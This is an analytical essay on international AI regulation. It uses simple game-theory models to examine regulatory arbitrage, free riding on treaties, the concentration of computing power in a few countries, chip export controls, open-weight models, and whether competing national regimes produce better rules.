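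Regulatory arbitrage can also expose people to harm from an activity that their own government restricts. xAI, which runs data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, put gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, Mississippi's environmental regulator at first classified the turbines as "temporary mobile engines", which exempted them from standard permits. Environmental groups say the turbines need permits, the regulator disagrees, and the case is in court. The dispute is about air pollution rules rather than AI rules, and xAI may have had other reasons to choose the site.

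A country with lax rules can also pressure others to loosen theirs. In an opinion piece for the FII Institute, Danny Tobey and John Gilluly of the law firm DLA Piper compare heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. They warn that any region acting alone will be compared with places where companies can invest and launch products more easily. Foreign competition may have contributed to the EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, but standards and national authorities were also late. The EU left its duties for general-purpose models in place, although it presumably most wants to attract the companies that develop them.

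Some spillovers are beneficial. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose contributors include people from American, Chinese and European organisations. Any government can read it for free. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) brought together AI scientists from different countries to set out priorities for safety research. But a government that considers only its own residents will do less of this work than would be best for the world, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

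### The three regions with spillovers

We can add harmful spillovers to Spolaore's example of North, Centre and South, though this extension is our inference and doesn't appear in his work. Suppose each separate government ignores outsiders and so imposes a harm of e per person on each of the other two regions. If all three regions govern themselves, each person bears k + 2e. In a union that removes the harm, people in the Centre bear k/3 and people in the North and South bear k/3 + h.

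The outer regions accept the union if

2k/3 + 2e ≥ h

and the union is worthwhile for the three regions together if

k + 3e ≥ h

With k = 3 and h = 5, the costs are as follows. The totals add up one person from each region.

| Harm e | Outer region, separate | Outer region, in union | Total, separate | Total, in union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 21 | 13 |

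The union fails both tests without spillovers and passes both when e is 2. When e is 1, the union is worthwhile, but the outer regions still reject it, as they sometimes do in the original example.

In both conditions, a spillover of e has the same effect as raising the fixed cost by 3e. A fully equipped AI regulator costs Britain about $1.20 per person, so in a world of three such countries, a harm of 40 cents per person from each foreign regime would matter as much as the regulator's entire cost.

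The example assumes that the union works. If the union removed only half of the harm, an outer region would bear 8 inside it when e is 2, and would prefer to govern itself and bear 7. The example also assumes that the regions have equal populations and that every separate regime causes the same harm, but a country with no AI developers may cause almost none.

### The advantage of staying out

So far, each region has chosen between a union of all three and no union at all. But the North could also stay out while the others unite. If their common rules make AI safer, the North benefits from that too. With e at 2, the costs are:

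| Arrangement | North | Centre | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| All in the union | 6 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| North alone stays out | 3 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 15 |

Outside the union, the North pays 3 for its own government and suffers no harm from the others. It is free riding, because it benefits from the union's rules without accepting them. The South now pays half of the union's fixed cost, lives under rules it dislikes, and still suffers a harm of 2 from the North. Leaving would reduce its total burden to 7, so it leaves too. All three regions end up separate and worse off than they would have been together.

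The union model avoids this problem because it assumes that only members receive the spillovers. If the North suffered a harm of 2 from each member even while outside the union, it would bear 7 there and would rather join. Alesina and colleagues call their assumption a simplification and say that relaxing it would not essentially change their results, but in the three-region example it determines whether the union survives.

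The result also depends on what the North expects. If it knows that the South will follow it out, it stays, because its cost is 6 in the union and 7 alone. But the Centre has good reason to keep the South, because the Centre's cost is 3.5 in a union of two and 7 alone. It could pay each person in the South 2, which would raise the Centre's cost to 5.5 and lower the South's to 6.5. If the North expects this payment, it can leave without the South following, and its cost is only 3.

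This calculation assumes that a union of two would keep the Centre's rules, that those rules would fully protect outsiders, and that the members could not punish the North.

### Treaties without an enforcer

No court can make a country sign a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks when countries would cooperate anyway. A treaty holds only if no country can gain by leaving it and the remaining members are willing to carry out the punishment they threatened rather than agree to overlook the departure.

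Barrett uses a game in which identical countries each choose whether to cooperate. If z countries cooperate, each cooperator gets dz − c and each other country gets bz, where c > d ≥ b > 0. Because c > d, a country that cooperates always gives up more than it gets back from its own contribution.

For example, suppose adopting a safety rule lowers a country's payoff by 2.5, and each adoption raises every country's payoff by 1, including the adopter's (so b and d are both 1). In a treaty of three, each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one member left, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by keeping the rule, so they would drop it and the country that left would get 0. This makes the threat credible, and the treaty holds because each member does better by staying.

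Suppose all 200 countries sign. Each gets 197.5. If one leaves, the other 199 carry on, because they still get 196.5 each and would get nothing if they stopped to punish it. The country that left gets 199. Other countries have the same reason to leave, until only three remain.

A treaty among 200 countries could hold if the rule cost each country 199.5. If one country left, the rule would no longer be worth keeping, so the others really would abandon it. But each country would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that a treaty among all the world's countries can be self-enforcing only when the gains from it are small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already found in two other models that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

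Barrett also finds that getting countries to sign is harder than getting them to comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to prevent departures also prevents cheating. This argument seems less convincing for AI, because the threat works only if the other members can see who is cheating. A country might sign a treaty and secretly train a model the treaty bans.

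The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how a treaty can escape the trap. Nearly every country joined, which Barrett attributes partly to its restrictions on trade between members and outsiders. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restrictions. In the three-region example, a penalty of more than 3 per person would keep the North in the union. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to buy AI services from outsiders or sell them chips, if they were willing to lose that trade themselves.

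The model may make the outlook for AI seem worse than it is, for two reasons. It treats all countries as equally important, but how frontier models are regulated may depend on three countries rather than 200. Barrett also says little about partial cooperation. In the table above, the union of Centre and South saves 6 out of a possible 8, even though the North free rides on it.

Some forms of cooperation give no one a reason to leave. De Neufville and Baum's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes conflicts between individual and collective interests from coordination problems, such as agreeing on a common platform. If most regulators accept safety reports in the same format, another regulator gains by using it too.

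### The sum, the weakest and the best

In the examples so far, each country's efforts add to everyone's protection. But Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, points out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution or the largest one. For example, a chain's strength depends on its weakest link, while only the successful searcher matters when many people look for the same cure.

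Suppose each of three countries can pay 2 for a precaution, and each country gets a benefit of 3 if all of them pay:

- If protection depends on total effort, each country's precaution is worth 1 to every country. Paying 2 brings a country only 1, so nobody pays.
- If it depends on the weakest contributor, the precautions are worth 3 to each country when all three pay and nothing otherwise. Once two have paid, the third gains by paying too.
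- If it depends on the best contributor, a single precaution gives every country 3. Each hopes that another will pay. If the cost were 5 instead of 2, no country would pay alone, although the three would together gain 9.

Hirshleifer accordingly finds that countries or people fall much further short of the right amount of the good when the best contributor determines how much there is than when total effort does, and come closer to it when the weakest contributor does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments where participants contributed in turn.

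Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same distinction to AI. They connect total effort with safety standards that many countries develop together, the weakest contributor with basic safety and monitoring everywhere, and the best contributor with breakthroughs such as formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification. It can also help to classify the risks themselves, though the following assignment is a judgement:

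| Protection depends on | AI risks that seem to fit |
|---|---|
| Total effort | AI-written fraud, routine cyberattacks |
| The weakest contributor | Public release of a model that can help make a biological weapon; a developer losing control of a very capable model |
| The best contributor | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for or prevent |

Fraud fits total effort because each country that stops some of it reduces the amount that reaches everyone, even if another country fails to stop it. Releasing a dangerous model is different because once one country allows the release, people anywhere can copy the model.

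This strongly affects free riding. Suppose, in the three-region example, everyone suffers a harm of 4 unless all three regions join the union. The North would then lose 7 outside the union and 6 inside it, so it would join. A treaty on the most dangerous models may therefore be easier to sustain than one on fraud, even though it needs more complete membership.

However, this argument holds only if every country fears the danger. If one government thinks biological misuse is very unlikely, it won't pay for the precaution, and its neighbours' precautions will do little good. Another government may want to act but have no staff who can test a model. Hirshleifer's result does not help in either case. Evidence might persuade the first government. Other countries could pay for the second government's regulator, which would protect them better than spending more on their own regulators.

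When reducing a danger requires a research breakthrough, having someone fund the research matters more than having a global regime. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may fund it alone if it expects to benefit enough. It may then keep the result to itself, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help people supervise a model or build a stronger one.

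### Do AI companies move to lighter rules?

A country without AI developers cannot be a weak link in regulating frontier models unless developers move there. Whether they benefit from moving depends on whether a rule applies to where they offer their models or where they are based.

The AI Act mainly regulates the EU market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply if it kept its European customers. The Act also covers systems whose outputs people use in the EU, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. But *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that opportunities for arbitrage remain. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* gives the example of a company that operates from a permissive country and reaches stricter ones through intermediaries.

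Rules on training, testing or data centres apply by location, so a company can avoid them by moving. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, a stage that the AI Act generally exempts. To prevent such accidents, governments would probably need location-based rules, which are the easiest to escape.

Many people expect companies to move to countries with looser AI rules. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight". In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala argues that developers facing burdensome audits might move to places with fewer restrictions, but he gives no examples of companies that have moved.

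The available evidence is mostly about intentions. An executive of Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that nearly 4 in 10 European startups would consider leaving the region to grow (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*). Among the fastest-growing startups, the share was over half. The figures come from a survey by the company, which has an interest in lighter rules. Many startups also said a lack of funding was making them reconsider their location.

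The evidence that companies delay or withdraw products is better. Tobey and Gilluly cite a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches and a third reported removing features to comply. They also report that OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, left both markets because of regulatory risk. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act cannot be the only reason. When a company withdraws a product, Europeans can no longer use it, but its development doesn't move to a country with weaker safety rules.

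A few cases point the other way. The German startup Langdock moved its legal headquarters from the US to Germany, which *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (Euronews, 2026) calls "highly unusual". Austria hopes that the EU can attract leading AI laboratories, and *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) suggests that Europe's legal stability has become an advantage as American politics disrupts companies such as Anthropic. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation later called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Companies apparently care about how predictable rules are as well as how strict they are.

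None of these examples involves a frontier developer moving its research to escape a safety law. But few if any governments have imposed research rules strict enough to be worth escaping, so we can't infer that developers would stay if a government did.

### Races to loosen rules

Governments may loosen their rules because they fear that companies will move, even if few would. Suppose two countries compete for developers worth 6 in total. Each country gets half if their rules are equally strict, but if one is laxer, it gets them all. A lax rule also causes accidents that cost each country 2.

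| Choices | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3 | 3 |
| First lax, second strict | 4 | −2 |
| Both lax | −1 | −1 |

Each country does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does, so both loosen them and end up at −1. Each would do so as long as the harm at home from its own lax rule is less than 3, however much harm that rule causes abroad.

Companies can face the same problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which each company cuts its spending on safety to develop faster, and safety ends up lower than the companies would like. A national law can stop this among the companies it covers, but they may still worry about foreign competitors.

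The race between countries to loosen their rules depends heavily on how easily developers can move. If a lax country attracted only a tenth of its neighbour's developers, it would gain 0.3 but lose 2 from accidents, so both countries would stay strict. Exaggerated claims that companies are about to leave could therefore do harm by giving governments that believe them a reason to loosen their rules.

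### Arbitrage or fragmentation

A government that wants to stop arbitrage can apply its rules to foreign companies or block their products. This can divide the market into incompatible regimes, which is the other risk in the trade-off from Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's article. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they describe how the choice arises.

If a government regulates, companies either comply or evade the rules. The government can tolerate the evasion, which leaves residents less protected, or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies may then leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship laws, and residents may lose access to the product.

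Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many governments make these choices. Countries may keep separate regimes and accept some evasion. They may harmonise their rules through treaties or mutual recognition. One powerful jurisdiction's rules may become the standard elsewhere. Finally, countries may insist on separate AI systems, whatever the drawbacks.

Competition policy is an encouraging precedent. A single country could block a large international merger at great cost, so national authorities had a strong reason to make their reviews more alike. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI rules will converge in the same way, because governments see AI as a matter of national security and industrial strength. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for things like computing infrastructure and training data, even if groups of allies cooperate on other matters.

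In the three-region example, fragmentation adds to the fixed cost because companies have to satisfy several regimes, while arbitrage adds to the harm e. A global regime could reduce both but would impose the heterogeneity cost h. Countries therefore face the choice between arbitrage and fragmentation mainly when they keep separate regimes.

But Lancieri and colleagues worry most about regulatory capture, especially that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same permissive rules. If a union in the three-region example did nothing to reduce the harm, an outer region would bear 10 inside the union, compared with 7 on its own.

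## What changes when a few countries hold most of the computing power?

In the three-region examples, every region could harm the others equally. In practice, most countries could not release a dangerous frontier model even if they had no AI rules, because nobody there has the compute to train one.

### Who has the compute

The research group Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models.

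Other measures give a similar picture. All of these use Epoch AI's data, the last through a chart by the writer Dror Poleg:

| Measure | Date | United States | China | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Use from other countries over the internet |
| Performance of AI computing clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | The same, and everything built since |
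| Compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | End of 2025 | 71% | Not counted | Other owners, and who rents the chips |
| Compute used to train frontier models | August 2026 | Nearly all, with China | Nearly all, with the US | Models outside the database |

These figures don't show exactly who could train a frontier model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that developers can rent chips in another country, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier developers. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's compute, but the estimate could be off by a factor of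 two in either direction.

Chip production is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Most other countries have little computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of where public cloud services offer AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the result as a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The census doesn't show how many chips each country has, and it leaves out companies'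 private data centres. It can also make a country look more independent than it is, because a foreign company may own the chips there and replacements may have to come from foreign suppliers.

### What a host state can do alone

A host state is a country where frontier developers or large AI data centres are located. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population and, by Epoch AI's estimate, over 70 percent of recent compute. Alesina and Spolaore's 1997 model measures a country's size by its population, and the later model of unions gives each country one vote. Having compute does not give a country more influence in either model.

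Suppose 190 governments voted to require six months of testing before any developer trained a larger model. If the United States refused, the rule would not cover most of the developers it was meant for. The United States could bind most of them without a treaty by passing the rule itself. Kenya's government can decide whether Kenyan hospitals may use the finished model, but it has no authority over how the developer trains or tests it.

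A country that hosts computing power has little reason to consider the people abroad whom its rules affect. If an AI accident harmed all people equally, Americans would bear about 4 percent of the damage. A US government that counted only harm to its own residents would ignore the other 96 percent when deciding how much safety to require.

### One host and two victims

We can adapt the three-region example to this case, though the result is again our inference and not Spolaore's. Let k be 3, and suppose all frontier developers are in the North. The North's rules impose a harm of e on each person in the Centre and the South, and those regions harm no one.

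If the North governs itself, each resident pays 3 for government. In a union, each pays 1 and also bears h, the loss from living under the common rule, which now includes whatever the region's developers lose. Joining saves each resident 2, so the North refuses any common rule that makes h greater than 2. The harm e doesn't affect this decision, because none of it falls on the North.

The costs below assume that h is 5 for the North and the South. Each total again adds the costs to one person from each region.

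| Harm e | North, separate | North, in union | Total, separate | Total, in union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 29 | 13 |

When every region harmed the others, a harm of 2 was enough to bring the outer regions into the union. Here the North stays out even at a harm of 10, although the union would cut the total cost by more than half. The Centre and the South can unite without it, but they have no developers for a common rule to bind.

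The regions might settle for a weaker rule. Suppose the harm falls in proportion to the rule's cost to the North, so that a rule costing 5 removes all the harm and one costing 2 removes 40 percent. The North would accept the weaker rule, but with e at 10, each of the other regions would still suffer a harm of 6.

Paying the North to accept the full rule could work better. The North would lose 3, while the Centre would gain 12 and the South 7, so the other two could easily compensate it. But each would prefer the other to pay, and a host that is paid to be careful has a reason to threaten carelessness. The payments would also be politically awkward because they would go to the United States, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund helps poorer countries comply.

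The Centre and the South could instead pressure the North by imposing a penalty for staying out, which would have to be greater than 3.

### A treaty among two or three governments

Concentrated computing power should make a global regime for frontier models easier to agree on. In Barrett's game, a treaty among 200 countries shrank until only three remained. If only three countries have frontier developers, a treaty among those three covers every frontier developer without the other 197 countries having to join.

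The same example shows how fragile this would be. The three countries kept to the treaty because any departure would make the other two give up. A single refusal therefore ends cooperation, and a host state can refuse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These first steps could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but they don't limit what developers may train. Public opinion may not push either government much further, since the American and Chinese publics were the only two in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey that had no preference for international rules.

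A treaty of this kind would also reflect the interests of the countries that wrote it. The United States and China both have reason to stop a model from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, and the rest of the world would benefit if they did. They have much less reason to care whether a model works safely in Swahili or is used to flood a small country's election with false stories. They could agree to keep the most capable models for themselves. That would reduce misuse, but other countries would lose access to useful models without having a say in the decision.

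Concentrating computing power in a few countries probably makes an agreement on a few extreme dangers more likely, but also makes that agreement less likely to reflect what most countries want. How far other states can correct this depends on what they can offer or withhold.

### The power to close a market

The EU has few frontier developers but about 450 million people whom developers want as customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies or governments elsewhere end up following EU rules. Companies may apply the EU's rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, or other governments may copy the rule into their own law.

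Siegmann and Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), expected both to happen for parts of the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They thought large American firms were especially likely to follow it worldwide for their "high-risk" systems. Whether companies do so depends largely on what it costs to make a separate version for Europe.

The company from earlier earns €10 a year from each resident, or €4.5 billion from the whole EU. If following a European rule on training cost it €300 million for its one worldwide model, and a separate European model cost €1 billion, it would follow the rule everywhere, and users in Brazil would get the safer model too. But the company can switch on a filter on the model's answers for Europeans alone, so we should expect European rules on training to spread further than rules on outputs.

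The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures show that most leading developers want to stay in the European market, but not how much the code changed their practices, since several already had safety policies of their own.

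Siegmann and Anderljung expected one of the stronger Brussels effects from the high-risk duties, but nobody can test that prediction yet because the duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. As the last section described, some developers have removed features for Europeans or left the market, which is closer to fragmentation than to a Brussels effect.

It is also hard to show that governments are imitating the Act. Antigua and Barbuda has studied it as a model, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses. But governments may write similar rules because they face similar problems.

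Closing a market also hurts the people in it. If European hospitals and firms depend on an American model, the Commission will hesitate to ban it, and the developer knows this. Host states can also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies would face tariffs and restrictions on chip exports.

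### Chips, minerals and licences

A country that supplies something developers need, such as chips, has more direct leverage. Global AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country that could buy no new chips for a year would end the year with about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Taiwan makes the chips, and China has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmakers require, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Using this leverage would put both at risk. Taiwan relies on American military support, and a wider disruption would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. Most countries have no such leverage, because they supply nothing that developers could not buy elsewhere.

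The United States has used its own position in the supply chain most actively. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing terms for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. (BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that grants the licences.)

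In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is small by frontier standards. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

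Few national laws reach as far as US export controls. A Malaysian company that rents computers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may need a licence from the US government. The controls mostly govern who gets computing power rather than how safely they use it, but a licence can carry other conditions. Under the January rule, for example, buyers in China must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register. The United States could in principle require safety tests in the same way. That would create something close to a global regime without a treaty, and other countries would have no vote on its terms.

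The controls also don't fully cut China off from restricted chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, though their firm sells supply-chain data and so has an interest in the subject. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

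In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. It would not restrict foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reports, nor would it cover technology that developers have already made public. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to keep AI from writing malicious software that could threaten critical infrastructure.

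### Why rivalry favours large blocs

Both governments present these controls as a matter of national security, which the 1997 model leaves out. Alesina and Spolaore added security in their article on conflict and defence spending. In the article's model, people from different countries meet at random and, with probability p, come into conflict over resources. If they divide the resources peacefully, each person gets a share v. In a conflict, the country that spends more on defence gets more.

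When all countries are the same size, they spend the same amount, so everyone still receives v and the spending is wasted. No country can safely stop. Each resident of a country with a share s of the world's population pays

pv(1 − s)/2

for defence, which is less in a larger country. The number of countries that voters choose becomes the whole number closest to

√((ga − pv)/2k)

With ga = 1 and k = 0.01, as before, the results are:

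| Expected stakes of conflict, pv | Number of countries | Defence cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.225 |

People who expect more conflict accept a government that suits them less well in return for cheaper protection. Alesina and Spolaore use this to explain why countries broke up after the Cold War, when the danger of a large war fell.

For AI, the resources at stake could be military and economic advantage, and defence could include compute. A small country that fears falling behind has a reason to join a bloc led by a host state and accept its rules on chips, data and model security, even if it would prefer different ones. If relations between the United States and China improved, the small country would have less reason to accept those rules. Rivalry may therefore produce fewer AI regimes than differences in preferences alone would.

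Concentrating computing power in a few countries is unlikely to produce a single global AI regulator. A single world country prevails in the model, which assumes that compatriots never fight each other, once pv exceeds about 0.96. That assumption makes sense for people who have merged their governments, but a treaty on AI would leave the United States and China as separate armed states. Alesina and Spolaore also leave out alliances, which resemble an AI bloc more than a merged country does, and acknowledge that small allies often free ride on large ones.

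Spolaore (2009), in *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, gives a simpler example of the waste. Three equal populations each spend half of their output on weapons, and the borders end up where they would have been without any. Everyone could consume twice as much if all three disarmed, but none can trust the others to do so. Similarly, if American and Chinese developers both skipped the same month of safety testing, neither would gain on the other, and both would have models that are less safe.

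People disagree about whether chip controls help or hurt here. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes one camp, which includes Anthropic, as arguing that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down too, and that tight controls make this possible. The other camp, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argues that controls push China to make its own chips and so end its dependence on American ones.

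Rhodium Group estimates that with strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, compared with 6 times without it. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own production. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, the ratio would be 3 to 5 in 2030. The wide ranges make it hard for either camp to win the argument. They also affect the prospects for a treaty, because a government that expects to catch up has a reason to delay negotiations.

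### What anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. In late 2026, the best of these open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones.

Downloadable models weaken a host state's control over use. If Washington cut off a country's access to American models, its hospitals and companies could run a downloaded model instead and would lose some months of progress. A country in the Compute South can run the model on its own chips, while one in the Compute Desert would have to rent chips from abroad.

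Open weights do much less to spread the power to develop models. A Brazilian company that downloads a Chinese model still depends on a developer in China to train the next one and on the Chinese government to allow its release. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Reuters had reported in July, AsiaOne adds, that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits could widen the gap between open and closed models.

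A country that leads in AI can use safety rules to delay access to dangerous models. Suppose an American law keeps a model that is good at breaking into computers away from the public, and open models are six months behind. Criminals will be able to download a similar model about six months later unless China also restricts its release. Software companies can use those months to find and repair weaknesses, so the American law is worth having even if China does nothing. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, since six months is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines.

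Compute still limits what people can do with a downloaded model. A government that wants millions of copies working at once needs large data centres, and a criminal group with a few dozen chips cannot run that many. But some attacks need only a few copies. To guard against those, a rule on frontier models has to bind every country whose developers might publish the weights, including countries some months behind the frontier.

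## Do competing national regimes produce better rules than a single one?

Most disagreement about AI rules seems to be within countries, so national regimes would bring people only slightly closer to the rules they want. But some arguments for many regimes would hold even if everyone wanted the same thing. People and companies can leave a badly run jurisdiction, and governments can learn from each other's successes and failures. One regulator's mistake may harm only the people under its rules, and no single authority has power over AI everywhere.

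### Leaving a bad regulator

In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people show which public services they want by moving to a town that offers them. He was mainly interested in people with different tastes, but the possibility of moving can also push a government to waste less. If two towns have equally good schools and one charges twice as much tax for them, the more expensive town will lose residents until it becomes less wasteful.

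Competition between local governments works best when moving is easy, people have many towns to choose from, and no town's policies affect outsiders. Very few people would emigrate because of an AI law, though they can sometimes use a foreign AI service without moving. Suppose one country's regulator takes two years to approve a medical chatbot that a neighbouring country approved in two months. If patients use the neighbour's version without harm, the slower regulator will find its delay hard to defend.

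Companies move more easily than people, but they choose the rules that suit them, so competition can also push governments to loosen rules too far. A lax rule can endanger people in other countries, who cannot escape the danger by moving. Competition should therefore improve rules on products such as AI tutors, whose users bear most of the harm, more than it improves rules on models that could help someone attack a foreign power grid.

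### Free riding on other countries' trials

In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007), people have since used his argument in the Court to defend state policies on matters from medical marijuana to jury trials.

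However, if every government can learn from a trial, each would prefer that another government pay for it. Callander and Harstad (2013) study this problem in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*. Their model has two districts, which could equally be countries, that want somewhat different policies. Each chooses a policy and then decides whether to pay for a trial that might improve it. After seeing both results, each keeps its own policy or copies the other's.

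Suppose two countries can each run a policy trial that costs 25 and has a one in three chance of producing an improvement worth 100. Each country would lose 16 by living under the policy the other prefers. If both test their preferred policies, and each copies the other's success when its own trial fails, each gains 27 on average. But if one country skips its trial and copies any success, it gains 28 on average, while the other gains only about 8.

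Each country can discourage the other from waiting for its results by making its own trial less useful to copy. Both therefore test policies that are further apart than the ones they prefer, and each ends up with about 24. Both would do better if they tested policies closer together, because a success in either country would then suit both.

The table shows each country's average gain, calculated from Callander and Harstad's formulas using the cost and chance of success in their numerical example.

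| Arrangement | Similar countries (lose 9 under the other's preferred policy) | Less similar countries (lose 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test the policies that are best for the pair | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Both test the policies they prefer | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Each makes its trial less useful to copy | 17.9 | 23.7 |
| A central government later picks one policy for both | 20.6 | 22.2 |

Without a central government, the similar countries do worse because each finds the other's results so useful that only a larger distortion will stop it from waiting for them.

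The central government in the last row waits for the results of any trials the countries choose to run, then imposes one policy on both, choosing a successful one if it can. A country that skips its trial now risks having to live under the other's failed policy, so it has more reason to experiment. But when both trials succeed, one country has to give up its own successful policy. In the example, the central government helps the similar countries and hurts the less similar ones.

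Callander and Harstad find that this kind of central rule can help only if trials are more likely to fail than succeed. The condition becomes stricter with more countries. With twenty, each trial would need less than a 5 percent chance of success. Central rules look better if uniformity is valuable in itself, for example because it spares companies from following several rulebooks. But separate countries could reach the best result on their own if each had to pay a suitable amount to copy another's success. An international fund that paid governments to run and publish trials might have a similar effect.

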